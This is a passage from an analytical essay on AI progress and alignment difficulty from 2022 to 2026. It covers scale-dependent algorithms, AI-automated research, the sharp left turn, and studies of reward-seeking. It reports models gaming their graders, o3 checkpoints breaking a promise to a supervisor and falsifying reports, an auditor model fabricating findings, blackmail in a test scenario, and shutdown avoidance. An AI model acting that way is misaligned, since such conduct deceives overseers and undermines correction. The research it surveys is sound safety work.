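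GPT-4 used around 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 2022, so these models used at most about five times as much. If the largest training runs had kept growing fourfold a year, they would have reached about 5 × 10^27 FLOP by 2026, fifty times McCandlish's upper limit of 10^26. That limit is about 320 times the compute used for GPT-3. Under the GPT-3 scaling law, an increase of that size would lower the loss by 24%, about as much as the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 did.

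The rest came from better methods, and estimates of how fast these improve vary enormously. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, the gain over four years is about 1,300-fold, so a run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 would match one of 1.3 × 10^29 FLOP using 2022 methods.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) tested the methods directly and found much smaller gains. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took a published recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained small models with different combinations of the two, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were mostly independent,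 so together they reduced the compute needed about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year. At sixfold a year, the reduction over the same period would have been about 47,000-fold.

Most of the improvement in data came from collecting more of the web and filtering it better. The 2019 collection held about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. By 2025, developers were training classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model. This work takes skill, but it adds nothing to our understanding of how intelligence works. Patel and Han warn that filtering may help large models less, because they can absorb a lot of poor text without much harm, while in a small model that text takes up capacity it needs.

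Part of the gap between 44-fold and 47,000-fold arises because Patel and Han tested only public methods, and only pretraining. But they also think their test, which used 10^19 FLOP, was too small to detect the main value of the work on models, which is that it lets developers use amounts of compute that would otherwise be useless. As networks and computing clusters grow, training tends to break down because the adjustments to the parameters explode or vanish, or the computers run out of memory. Many of the best-known innovations fixed such problems.

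### Ideas that work only at large scale

Some ideas, called scale-dependent algorithms, save little compute in a small training run but a great deal in a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues (2025) found them while checking an earlier estimate that better methods had made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed the main innovations from small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain, and other published results added less than another factor of ten. They then trained LSTMs and Transformers at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. Extrapolating to the largest models of 2023 brought the total to 6,930-fold, mostly from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers.

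The effect follows from the form of the scaling laws. Suppose that an old method has a loss of C^−0.04 and a new one has a loss of C^−0.05, where C is compute in units that make the two equal at C = 1. To match the new method at compute C, the old one needs C^1.25, so the new method is C^0.25 times as efficient. That is a factor of 10 at 10,000 units and a factor of 100 at 100 million. If the two exponents were the same, the advantage would be the same at every scale.

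Most of the progress came from combining scale with new ideas, so it makes little sense to ask what share came from each. A developer with an LSTM and a huge budget would have wasted most of the money. In 2017, a Transformer on a small computer looked like a modest improvement. Branwen's strong scaling hypothesis starts from a scalable architecture, but it leaves open how many more such discoveries developers will need.

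Scale-dependence also affects forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without needing more chips. Forecasters often decide whether this is possible by calculating

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency ÷ growth rate of research effort

If r is above 1, each improvement makes the next one come sooner, and if it is below 1, progress slows. The usual data come from years when training runs were growing, which made new algorithms look better than they would have at a fixed scale.

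Davidson's *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026) uses invented numbers to show how large the error might be. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. The old algorithms would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the better model, so the new ones seem 3.3 times as efficient. But if the company uses the new algorithms to train a model with only 10^25 FLOP, the old ones need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match it, so the real gain at a fixed scale is 2.5-fold.

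Davidson thinks this effect is small because he guesses that companies compare each model with a recent one. Compute grows only a few-fold in a year, far less than it grew over the decade that Gundlach and colleagues studied. In the example, the growth rate falls by about a quarter. An r that had seemed to be 2 would still be well above 1, but an r that had seemed to be 1.2 would drop to about 0.9, and the explosion wouldn't happen. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the measurements that would settle the question.

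### Whether a missing idea still means a long wait

People who think AGI needs new ideas usually expect it to take longer. That expectation rests partly on how long people take to find ideas, so it weakens if AI can find them faster.

AI already does a good deal of research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models, which is a reason for caution. Claude's share of the progress may also be smaller than its share of the work, since researchers may hand over routine tasks first. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did everything else at their old speed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup could be larger, because people also use AI in the work they lead themselves.

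Automating routine work doesn't help much if the hard part is deciding what to try. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) tested how well AI makes those decisions, using eight open-ended AI research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while a fixed coding agent ran them, so programming skill made little difference. Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of 24 human experts on each task. That efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and a researcher who needs less than half as much per result can try more than twice as many ideas.

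METR estimated in November that Anthropic's scores on its own capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI had probably caused much of the acceleration, but had no decisive evidence.

Late in 2026, *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread that began in 2024, offered a different explanation for Anthropic's faster progress. Anthropic may simply have started large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Nobody credited coding agents with that, because they were not yet good enough. Anthropic's progress did not speed up then, but it roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. If AI assistance had caused a second acceleration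 on top of the first, some company should by now be progressing four times as fast as before, and none is.

This is a strong objection to reading the 1.9-fold figure as a measure of AI's contribution, but a weaker one against TasteVal, which measured research skill directly. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) points out that if AI did not cause the faster progress, each unit of human research must have produced more progress than before, which is also a reason to expect fast progress in future. He accepts that extra research labour has so far roughly doubled the speed of progress without a shortage of compute for experiments, but thinks a shortage could still come later.

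Such a shortage would most hinder research on scale-dependent ideas. Davidson gives a hypothetical example using mixture of experts, a design in which only some parts of the network process each token. In the example, the design multiplies efficiency by 1.1 at 10^20 FLOP and by 4 at 10^25 FLOP. An AI researcher with a small budget would see a 10% gain and might mistake it for noise. Measuring the larger gain would require a run 100,000 times larger, and thinking faster wouldn't make that run cheaper.

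Suppose nevertheless that AGI needs an idea that would take researchers 20 years to find at their old pace. If AI doubles that pace, the wait is 10 years. If the speed-up starts at twofold and itself doubles every year, the wait is only about 3 years. So even someone who is sure that an idea is missing can no longer conclude from this that AGI is decades away.

The calculation assumes that AI speeds up the search for this idea as much as it speeds up other research. That is plausible for a better optimizer or a better mixture of training data, because a researcher can try many candidates and keep the one with the lowest loss. It is less clear for a new paradigm of the sort Steven Byrnes expects. Its first versions might score worse than existing models, and a search that keeps whatever scores best would discard them. Pachocki thinks AI could conceivably bring many advances in pretraining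 as soon as 2027, as it already has in mathematics. But mathematicians can check whether a proof is correct, and nobody has a comparable test for identifying an early version of a better paradigm.

### Easy to copy, expensive to discover

The evidence from 2026 supports "easy in ideas" better than the other two senses of "easy", at least for progress so far. Researchers found many improvements after GPT-3, but the ones that mattered most were large-scale reinforcement learning, better data and ways to keep huge training runs from breaking down. None of these required a new account of what intelligence is. The main gap in this evidence, which Epoch AI pointed out, is that the measures that accelerated cover mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Progress on work that is hard to check may not have sped up as much. If a basic idea is missing, it is most likely one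 needed for that kind of work.

The spread of reasoning training is some evidence that these methods are easy to find, but it mainly shows that the method is easy to copy. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic got the same acceleration from reasoning training as OpenAI did, about a year later, and by July 2026 Ivanov could collect 19 open-weight reasoning models. The later developers already knew that the method worked, and Norbert Wiener thought that the same kind of knowledge was the only real secret of the atomic bomb.

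The first company to build a model needs more compute than those that follow. Anthropic's training run used less than 10^26 FLOP, which is small by the standards of forecasts made in 2020, but the company got there only after using a great deal of compute on experiments. Once the methods are known, the compute needed keeps falling. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a developer who waits two years can match a model using one thirty-sixth of the compute it originally took.

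## 2022 to 2026: how hard alignment has proved for systems built by scaling

Christiano argued in 2016 that people could build AGI without learning much about how to align it. Researchers can now compare his argument with ten years in which developers built far more capable systems, mostly with methods they already had. They disagree about what those years show, mainly because they disagree about whether success in aligning today's models is evidence about much more capable ones.

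They also set different standards for success. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) set a very low one, saying he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one decisive engineering task with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought researchers were not on course to achieve even that, but that if they could, getting the chance below 5% would probably take only slightly more effort. His pessimism was about whether a powerful AGI would kill people on that scale, so polite chatbots are not much evidence against it.

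### The sharp left turn

Soares gives the main reason for this pessimism in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that some AI will eventually become general enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology without special training in them, and that its abilities will carry over to its new situation better than its good behaviour will. He calls this the "sharp left turn". It doesn't require the AI to rewrite its own code, since humans overtook the other animals without being able to redesign their brains.

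Soares's argument depends on a difference between abilities and goals. Many different training tasks teach the same lessons about reasoning accurately and planning well, so a system that has learned some of these lessons tends to pick up the rest. He compares this to sliding into a well. But good reasoning is equally useful for any goal, and nothing similar pulls a system towards the goals its developers intended. A system that plans well will also notice that it can't achieve its goals if somebody switches it off, which works against any habit of accepting shutdown.

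Soares imagines a company that trains AI systems in video games. The systems learn to follow instructions in English, to accept shutdown by letting certain characters remove them from the game, and to answer moral questions correctly, so the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes far more capable, and the training that made it accept shutdown stops working, even though the training that made it think more clearly still works.

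Soares's only real example is human evolution, which produced people who use birth control. Critics reply that developers, unlike natural selection, can plan ahead. Soares accepts that developers have a better chance but doesn't think existing proposals make good use of it.

Soares's claim is also hard to test, because he expects models to keep improving on alignment tests until the turn, which he acknowledges is inconvenient. A technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and so could AI systems that passed certain levels of ability without a turn, but he could not specify those levels in advance. AI systems now do original mathematics, and their behaviour has not obviously collapsed. This is some evidence against a turn at their level of ability, though we can't tell how much without knowing where he expected one.

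Other people think that alignment generalises further than capabilities, because it is often easier to know what people want, such as a cure for cancer, than to achieve it. Roger Dearnaley (2026), in *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, estimates that a passable description of human values would take up about a gigabyte. Nobody could write that out by hand as a reward, but language models learn it from ordinary text. However, Dearnaley adds that the risk of extinction comes from an AI that doesn't care what people want, even if it understands them perfectly well.

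Dearnaley also thinks that alignment has its own well, meaning that a nearly aligned system could become a fully aligned one, because a sufficiently well-aligned AI would want to help its developers find and correct its remaining faults. This is a good answer to Soares if developers can tell when a system is close enough, but a badly aligned system would have a reason to offer the same help and then mislead them.

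Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, suggests that the two sides partly assume different amounts of supervision. People who check an AI's work as it goes can correct it when it misapplies what it has learned, but an AI that works out new ideas alone for a long time may end up far from anything that anyone has checked. Byrnes is mostly pessimistic, and developers are giving AI systems longer and longer tasks.

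### How much influence training gives developers

*AI is easy to control* (2023), by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, took nearly the opposite view from Soares and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Its argument, much of which Byrnes (2023) quotes in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, compares training an AI with bringing up a child. Parents can only set an example, reward and punish, yet most children grow up to be reasonably decent. Developers can read and change every number in a neural network, reset its memory, and repeat an experiment as often as they like. If an AI were secretly planning to kill people, Belrose and Pope argued, gradient descent would tend to take apart the circuits behind the plan and reuse them for something that improved the AI's performance.

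In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, Soares replied that having a network's parameters is far from understanding what goes on inside it. Byrnes proposed a description that he thought both sides could accept. In his description, developers can inspect and adjust every parameter of a language model, but if it answers "apple" instead of "banana", they might need decades of work to explain why satisfactorily, whereas the designers of an aircraft that pitches to the left in thin air could probably explain that quite quickly. Belrose and Pope's argument depends more on being able to influence a model than on understanding it, so the lack of understanding is only a partial objection.

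Byrnes's more serious objection was that the argument might not apply to AGI at all. He expects AGI to learn continuously, as people do, so the results of an experiment on it might be out of date by the next day. People can also keep a secret desire for years without their brains removing it. Belrose answered that the argument doesn't depend on AGI resembling a language model, only on developers aligning it by directly adjusting its network.

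But even for a language model, the argument about secret plans works only if the plan makes the model perform worse in training. If a model scores just as well with the wrong goal as with the right one, gradient descent does not correct the goal.

More recent experiments suggest that developers have a lot of influence over how models behave, but can't always predict its effects. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied unwanted behaviours in a version of Google's Gemini, including confusion about the date and a willingness to commit blackmail in a contrived scenario. The model was trained on answers written by another model, and deleting the answers that showed an unwanted behaviour worked surprisingly badly as a way to remove it. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the behaviour, while deleting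 the prompts did not. Engels and Nanda don't know exactly what in the data passes the behaviour on.

OpenAI researchers got a more encouraging result in 2026. They used reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios to reward traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction, and the model improved on several other alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, repeated this with their own data on a small open model, which also became harder to talk into playing a hostile character. Their results on other models were much weaker. They suspect their data was not good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.

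### Whether today's models are the right ones to study

In *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis agreed with the optimists about language models, writing that developers could make them a thousand times larger without ending the world. He thought an AI would be dangerous if it could privately work out a plan and change the world to fit it, as people do. Language models lacked this ability, he thought, so they would never make great scientific discoveries, which also required it. Developers who removed this limit would therefore also remove what made their models safe, and the change might be so small that they kept relying on old safety results.

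A commenter replied that AI systems could become very useful before they became much smarter than people. A system built from language models might automate research while doing all its complicated planning in written reasoning that people could read. The commenter gave this about a 15% chance, and another thought it much more likely. The first commenter also thought researchers could learn a lot from "model organisms", models deliberately trained to have a particular fault. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not have been entirely accurate, but stood by the main claim that an AGI may not think the way today's models do.

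His prediction about discoveries has failed for language models with heavy reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning may have been the small change he warned about. If so, today's models already belong to the class that worried him, and experiments on them are relevant. Alternatively, discoveries may not require the dangerous kind of planning, in which case his argument no longer links ability to danger. Either way, researchers can learn more about AGI from current models than he expected.

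### Checking whether a system is aligned

Leo Gao, an alignment researcher, considered what would follow if AGI were a slightly better version of today's models, though he didn't think this likely. Such an AGI might be about as well aligned as current models, which he considered good enough for a first step. It would then build and align a more capable successor, which would do the same, and so on up to superintelligence. Gao expected that at some point an AI could build its successor but not align it, because capability is easier to verify than alignment.

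Alignment is harder to test than superintelligence. You can test for superintelligence by asking a system to make a trillion dollars, since even cheating on that scale, such as by hacking a bank, takes enormous ability. To test for alignment, you have to distinguish a system that means well from one that is pretending to, which gets harder as the system gets better at pretending.

Trial and error therefore helps capability more than alignment. Developers can try a thousand changes to a model and keep the ones that raise its capability scores. If they do the same with an alignment test, they will keep some changes that make the model better aligned and others that only make it better at passing the test.

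Small errors add up over a chain of successors. If each AI has a 95% chance of aligning the next, all ten steps in a chain succeed only 60% of the time, compared with 90% if each chance is 99%. This assumes that nobody notices and fixes a failure, which is reasonable only if alignment is that hard to check.

Gao acknowledged that capability can't be measured perfectly either, since developers end up training for the benchmarks. He suggested looking for a property that would guarantee alignment and is harder to achieve than alignment but easier to check. Nobody has found one yet. The scenario also made him take work on current models more seriously, because a model much like them would be the first in the chain.

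In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to look for hidden bad behaviour in other models. They first rewarded it for finding worrying behaviour, and it learned to manufacture alarming findings. When they also tried rewarding it on models with a planted bad behaviour, it learned to announce conclusions it had not established. They then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model, and included models with nothing to find. After this training, Haiku rarely raised false alarms and scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for the much larger Claude Opus 4.6.

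So researchers can train a model to check alignment if they are careful about the reward. But Rosu and Wang knew what the auditor should find because they had planted the bad behaviour themselves. Nobody knows this in advance for a new model that might be hiding something its developers did not put there.

### Steam engines, Apollo and P versus NP

In 2023 Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed an informal scale for the difficulty of alignment. It runs from trivial to impossible, and the steps between are building a steam engine, landing on the Moon, and solving P versus NP, a famous open problem in computer science. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* (Sammy Martin, 2023) replaced this with a scale based on which techniques would be enough to align AI that transforms the world.

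| Level | What would be enough | Why easier methods would fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Avoiding obviously bad goals | |
| 2–3 | Feedback from people, then from AI as well | Simple instructions don't cover unusual cases |
| 4–5 | AI help in judging work that people can't judge alone, then AI help in improving the supervision | A capable model learns to please human judges |
| 6 | Also looking for signs of deception inside the network | Deception arises even if the judges make no mistakes about behaviour |
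| 7 | Experiments on dangerous systems that people can still contain | Models learn to hide from the tools used at level 6 |
| 8 | Theory that researchers work out in advance | A sharp left turn comes too quickly for experiments |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning | Nobody can align a deep learning system |
| 10 | Nothing | Alignment is impossible in principle |

Martin put the methods companies were using in 2023 between levels 2 and 3. The levels only rank difficulty, and Martin thought the biggest jumps came between 5 and 6 and between 7 and 8. *How difficult is AI Alignment?*, a follow-up, adds that at higher levels alignment is harder to verify and alignment research has less in common with capabilities research.

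The scale explains a common disagreement among researchers, who may agree completely about what better human feedback does to current models but disagree about whether it solves alignment. Someone who thinks alignment is at level 2 sees it as the solution, while someone at level 6 sees it as a way to make models more profitable while hiding what is wrong with them.

Dearnaley tried to estimate how much work each of Olah's comparisons had taken, with AI models doing most of the research for the estimates.

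| Project | Person-years | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 15,000–30,000 | About 200 years |
| Rocketry, up to the end of the Apollo programme | 3.3–3.7 million | 69 years |
| P versus NP, so far | 3,000–6,000 | 55 years |
| AI safety and alignment, so far | 3,600–27,000 | 25 years |

The range for alignment is wide because the AI models' estimates differed, and Dearnaley combined the lowest and highest. The geometric mean of those two is about 10,000 person-years. Dearnaley then asked how far the other projects had got after that much work. Steam engine safety reached 10,000 person-years in the 1880s, when it was nearly finished. Rocketry reached it in about 1950, when American engineers were still working from captured German missiles. Dearnaley thinks alignment is less advanced than steam engine safety was at that point but more advanced than rocketry was. If so, alignment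 would be harder than making steam engines safe but probably easier than Apollo.

After surveying recent progress, Dearnaley guesses that alignment work is about 10% done, or perhaps 20% excluding the more routine parts. He calls this a gut feeling, and the person-year comparisons add little support. You can't judge whether alignment is further along than rocketry was in 1950 without already having an opinion about how much alignment work is left. The steam engine total also consists mostly of boiler inspections, which have little in common with research.

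If the estimate is right, alignment will not be finished soon. The field grows by roughly 20% a year, so in five years researchers will have done about 2.5 times as much total work as they have now, which would bring them between 25% and 50% of the way. With growth of 50% a year, they would have done four times as much and be 40% to 80% of the way. These figures also assume that adding people always speeds up the work, which isn't true of research that has to happen in sequence.

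P versus NP has taken less work than steam engine safety, so beyond Apollo the difficulty scale measures how much a solution depends on a new idea. Dearnaley thinks alignment belongs beyond Apollo only if most current work won't help with superintelligence and the solution depends on an abstract advance that hardly anyone is working on. He doubts this, because safety in most fields comes from adding one precaution after another, but he can't rule it out.

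Problems of that kind may now take less time to solve. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP that had been open since the late 1970s. A computer can check a proof, but nobody has a comparable test for a new theory of alignment.

Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025) that the hard part is still to come. He thought most current models were fairly well aligned. If developers only had to train away faults they could easily see, he would put the problem near the easy end of Olah's scale. But he expected they would also have to supervise systems smarter than themselves and make sure models behaved well for the right reasons. He was especially worried about reinforcement learning on long real-world tasks, because it could favour models that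 try to gain power.

Hubinger and Dearnaley could both be right, since an optimist who thinks the work is 10% done also believes most of it remains. They differ mainly in how much of the remaining work they expect to resemble what researchers have already done.

### Whether o3 worked for its developers or its grader

Reinforcement learning needs a grader, a program or model that scores each attempt. A model can get high scores by learning to do what its developers want, or by learning to work out what the grader rewards. It behaves the same way in both cases as long as the grader's scores match what the developers want.

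*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) changes what a model believes about its grader to test whether the model seeks reward. The team, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, generated thousands of fake articles, memos and textbooks and trained two copies of a model on them. One copy read that OpenAI's grader preferred double quotation marks in code and that the company's leadership preferred single ones. The other read the reverse, and both copies then wrote code.

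Let R₁ be how often the first copy used double quotation marks, and R₂ how often the second did. The team measured

gap = ln(R₁ / (1 − R₁)) − ln(R₂ / (1 − R₂))

A positive gap means that the model followed the grader. The documents had to describe two opposing preferences because, in earlier trials, models that read about one party's preference behaved as if the others shared it.

To test the method, the team trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one each to please graders, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right target in nearly every case, but the version meant to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. The team thinks this version had not fully learned its role.

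They then took four checkpoints (versions saved during training) from a run that developed the abilities of OpenAI's o3, without safety training. They made 36 altered copies of each, covering three matters of coding style and every pairing of the grader, users, the leadership and an invented EU law. Across 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones, whichever of the other three it was paired with. Their preferences among those three changed much less. The trend toward the grader was strong on two of the four main tests and mixed on the other two.

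The team also tested something more important than quotation marks. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain editing tool, but then needs that tool to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Ratio of the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 2 |
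| Late | 87% | 9% | 68 |

The late checkpoint was already breaking the promise at nearly the 87% rate before it read any of the documents, so its behavior changed more when it learned that the grader valued honesty. It could behave honestly, but mostly did so when it expected a reward. In a second test, where the model was under pressure to falsify reports, the difference in behavior between the two beliefs was also much larger for the late checkpoint.

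Belrose and Pope's argument about gradient descent fails in this situation. When a model has learned the wrong rule, developers usually add examples on which the right and wrong rules give different answers. But a model that correctly guesses what its grader wants gets a high score on every example, so adding examples doesn't correct it.

These checkpoints had no safety training, so the results may not apply to the o3 that OpenAI released. The effect may also not be general. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this type of reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. But Højmark and colleagues found that gpt-oss-120b followed the grader more after other researchers had trained it to cheat on tests. Its average shift towards the grader's preferred style rose from 33 to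 86 percentage points. In Kimi K2.5, another open model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points.

There are theoretical reasons to expect the problem to grow. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits spread during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. An earlier post, *Physics of RL*, reached a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety makes reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

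Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose each round of training doubles the strength of every strategy that worked in it, and a trick suited to one environment starts 100 times as strong as reward-seeking. After ten rounds in the same environment, both have doubled ten times and the trick is still 100 times as strong. If the ten rounds instead use ten different environments, each with its own trick, each trick doubles only once, while reward-seeking doubles ten times, to 1,024 times its original strength. It ends up about five times as strong as any trick.

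Developers train models in varied environments to make them more general. If the prediction is right, this variety helps bring developers closer to AGI but also makes their models more likely to work for the grader. This is easy to test by training similar models on different numbers of environments and measuring the gap in each model.

AI agents can also do damage outside the test they are taking. *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts how an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation led to a break-in in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

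### Safety scores and automated researchers

Larger models may do better on a safety test only because they do better on tests in general. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues gave each of many models a capability score based on its results on ordinary benchmarks, then checked how closely scores on various safety benchmarks followed it. Scores on tests of truthfulness and of knowledge about ethics followed it closely, so scaling alone would raise them. Resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, depended much less on capability. More capable models also had more knowledge of how to make dangerous weapons, which is worse for safety.

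The models in that study are now old, but the method is still useful for deciding what to work on. A company will improve anything that rises with capability whether or not it cares about safety, so safety researchers can add more by working on the rest.

AI systems can now do some of that work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built automated researchers from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave them ten problems to fix, including deception, flattery and jailbreaks. Each researcher read the literature, proposed a way to train a model, tried it for about half an hour on a single processor, and kept improving the result. The researcher also had to preserve most of the model's general ability, so it could not succeed just by making the model refuse everything or by making the model more capable.

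The best automated methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop methods for the same benchmarks. The automated methods also worked on a benchmark the automated researchers had not trained for, in long audits by another AI, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Starting from the human researchers' ideas did not improve the results. The experiment shows that AI can already fix many of the faults that companies see in their models, but eight hours is too short a time to conclude that Claude is the better alignment researcher overall.

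Chen and colleagues chose these problems because a benchmark could measure success. They contrast these problems with ones that are hard to supervise, such as getting a model to reveal what it really knows. An automated researcher working on the hard-to-supervise problems could be dangerous, because people might not notice its mistakes.

### Experiments and the conceptual work that remains

Researchers can already study a large part of alignment by experiment. They can measure deception, flattery and jailbreaks, plant faults in models to see whether an auditor finds them, and track how reward-seeking changes during training. These experiments correspond roughly to levels 1 to 6 of Martin's scale, though success on today's models doesn't guarantee success at the same level on more capable ones.

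Reward-seeking also went from being a conceptual problem to an experimental one. People had worried for years that a model might behave well only to please whoever was scoring it, but they had no good way to test this. Højmark and colleagues defined reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change, which let them run hundreds of tests. This supports Christiano's view that researchers can study many of the dangers in the laboratory, and finding the definition took far less than the 25 years in Soares's toy model.

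Other questions have no such definition yet. It isn't clear what a reward-seeking model would pursue when nobody is grading it, so its behaviour under a grader is a poor guide to what it would do if it no longer needed anyone's approval. Nobody knows what evidence would show that a system much smarter than its supervisors behaves well for the right reasons. Researchers also can't look for Soares's sharp left turn until someone specifies which change in ability would cause it.

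Betley (2026) argues in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* that alignment science also suffers from a poor vocabulary. He suggests describing a model by its "cognitive patterns", the internal computations that influence its behaviour and that training can strengthen or weaken. This might make it easier to ask which pattern produced a piece of good behaviour and whether that pattern would still operate in a new situation.

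AI may not speed up this part of the work as much as the rest. The automated researchers succeeded because they had a score to improve, and these questions have no score that anyone should trust. Suppose half the remaining work is experimental and half conceptual, and AI makes the experiments ten times faster but doesn't help with the concepts. The whole project then takes 55% as long as it would have, and researchers spend about 91% of that time on the conceptual half.
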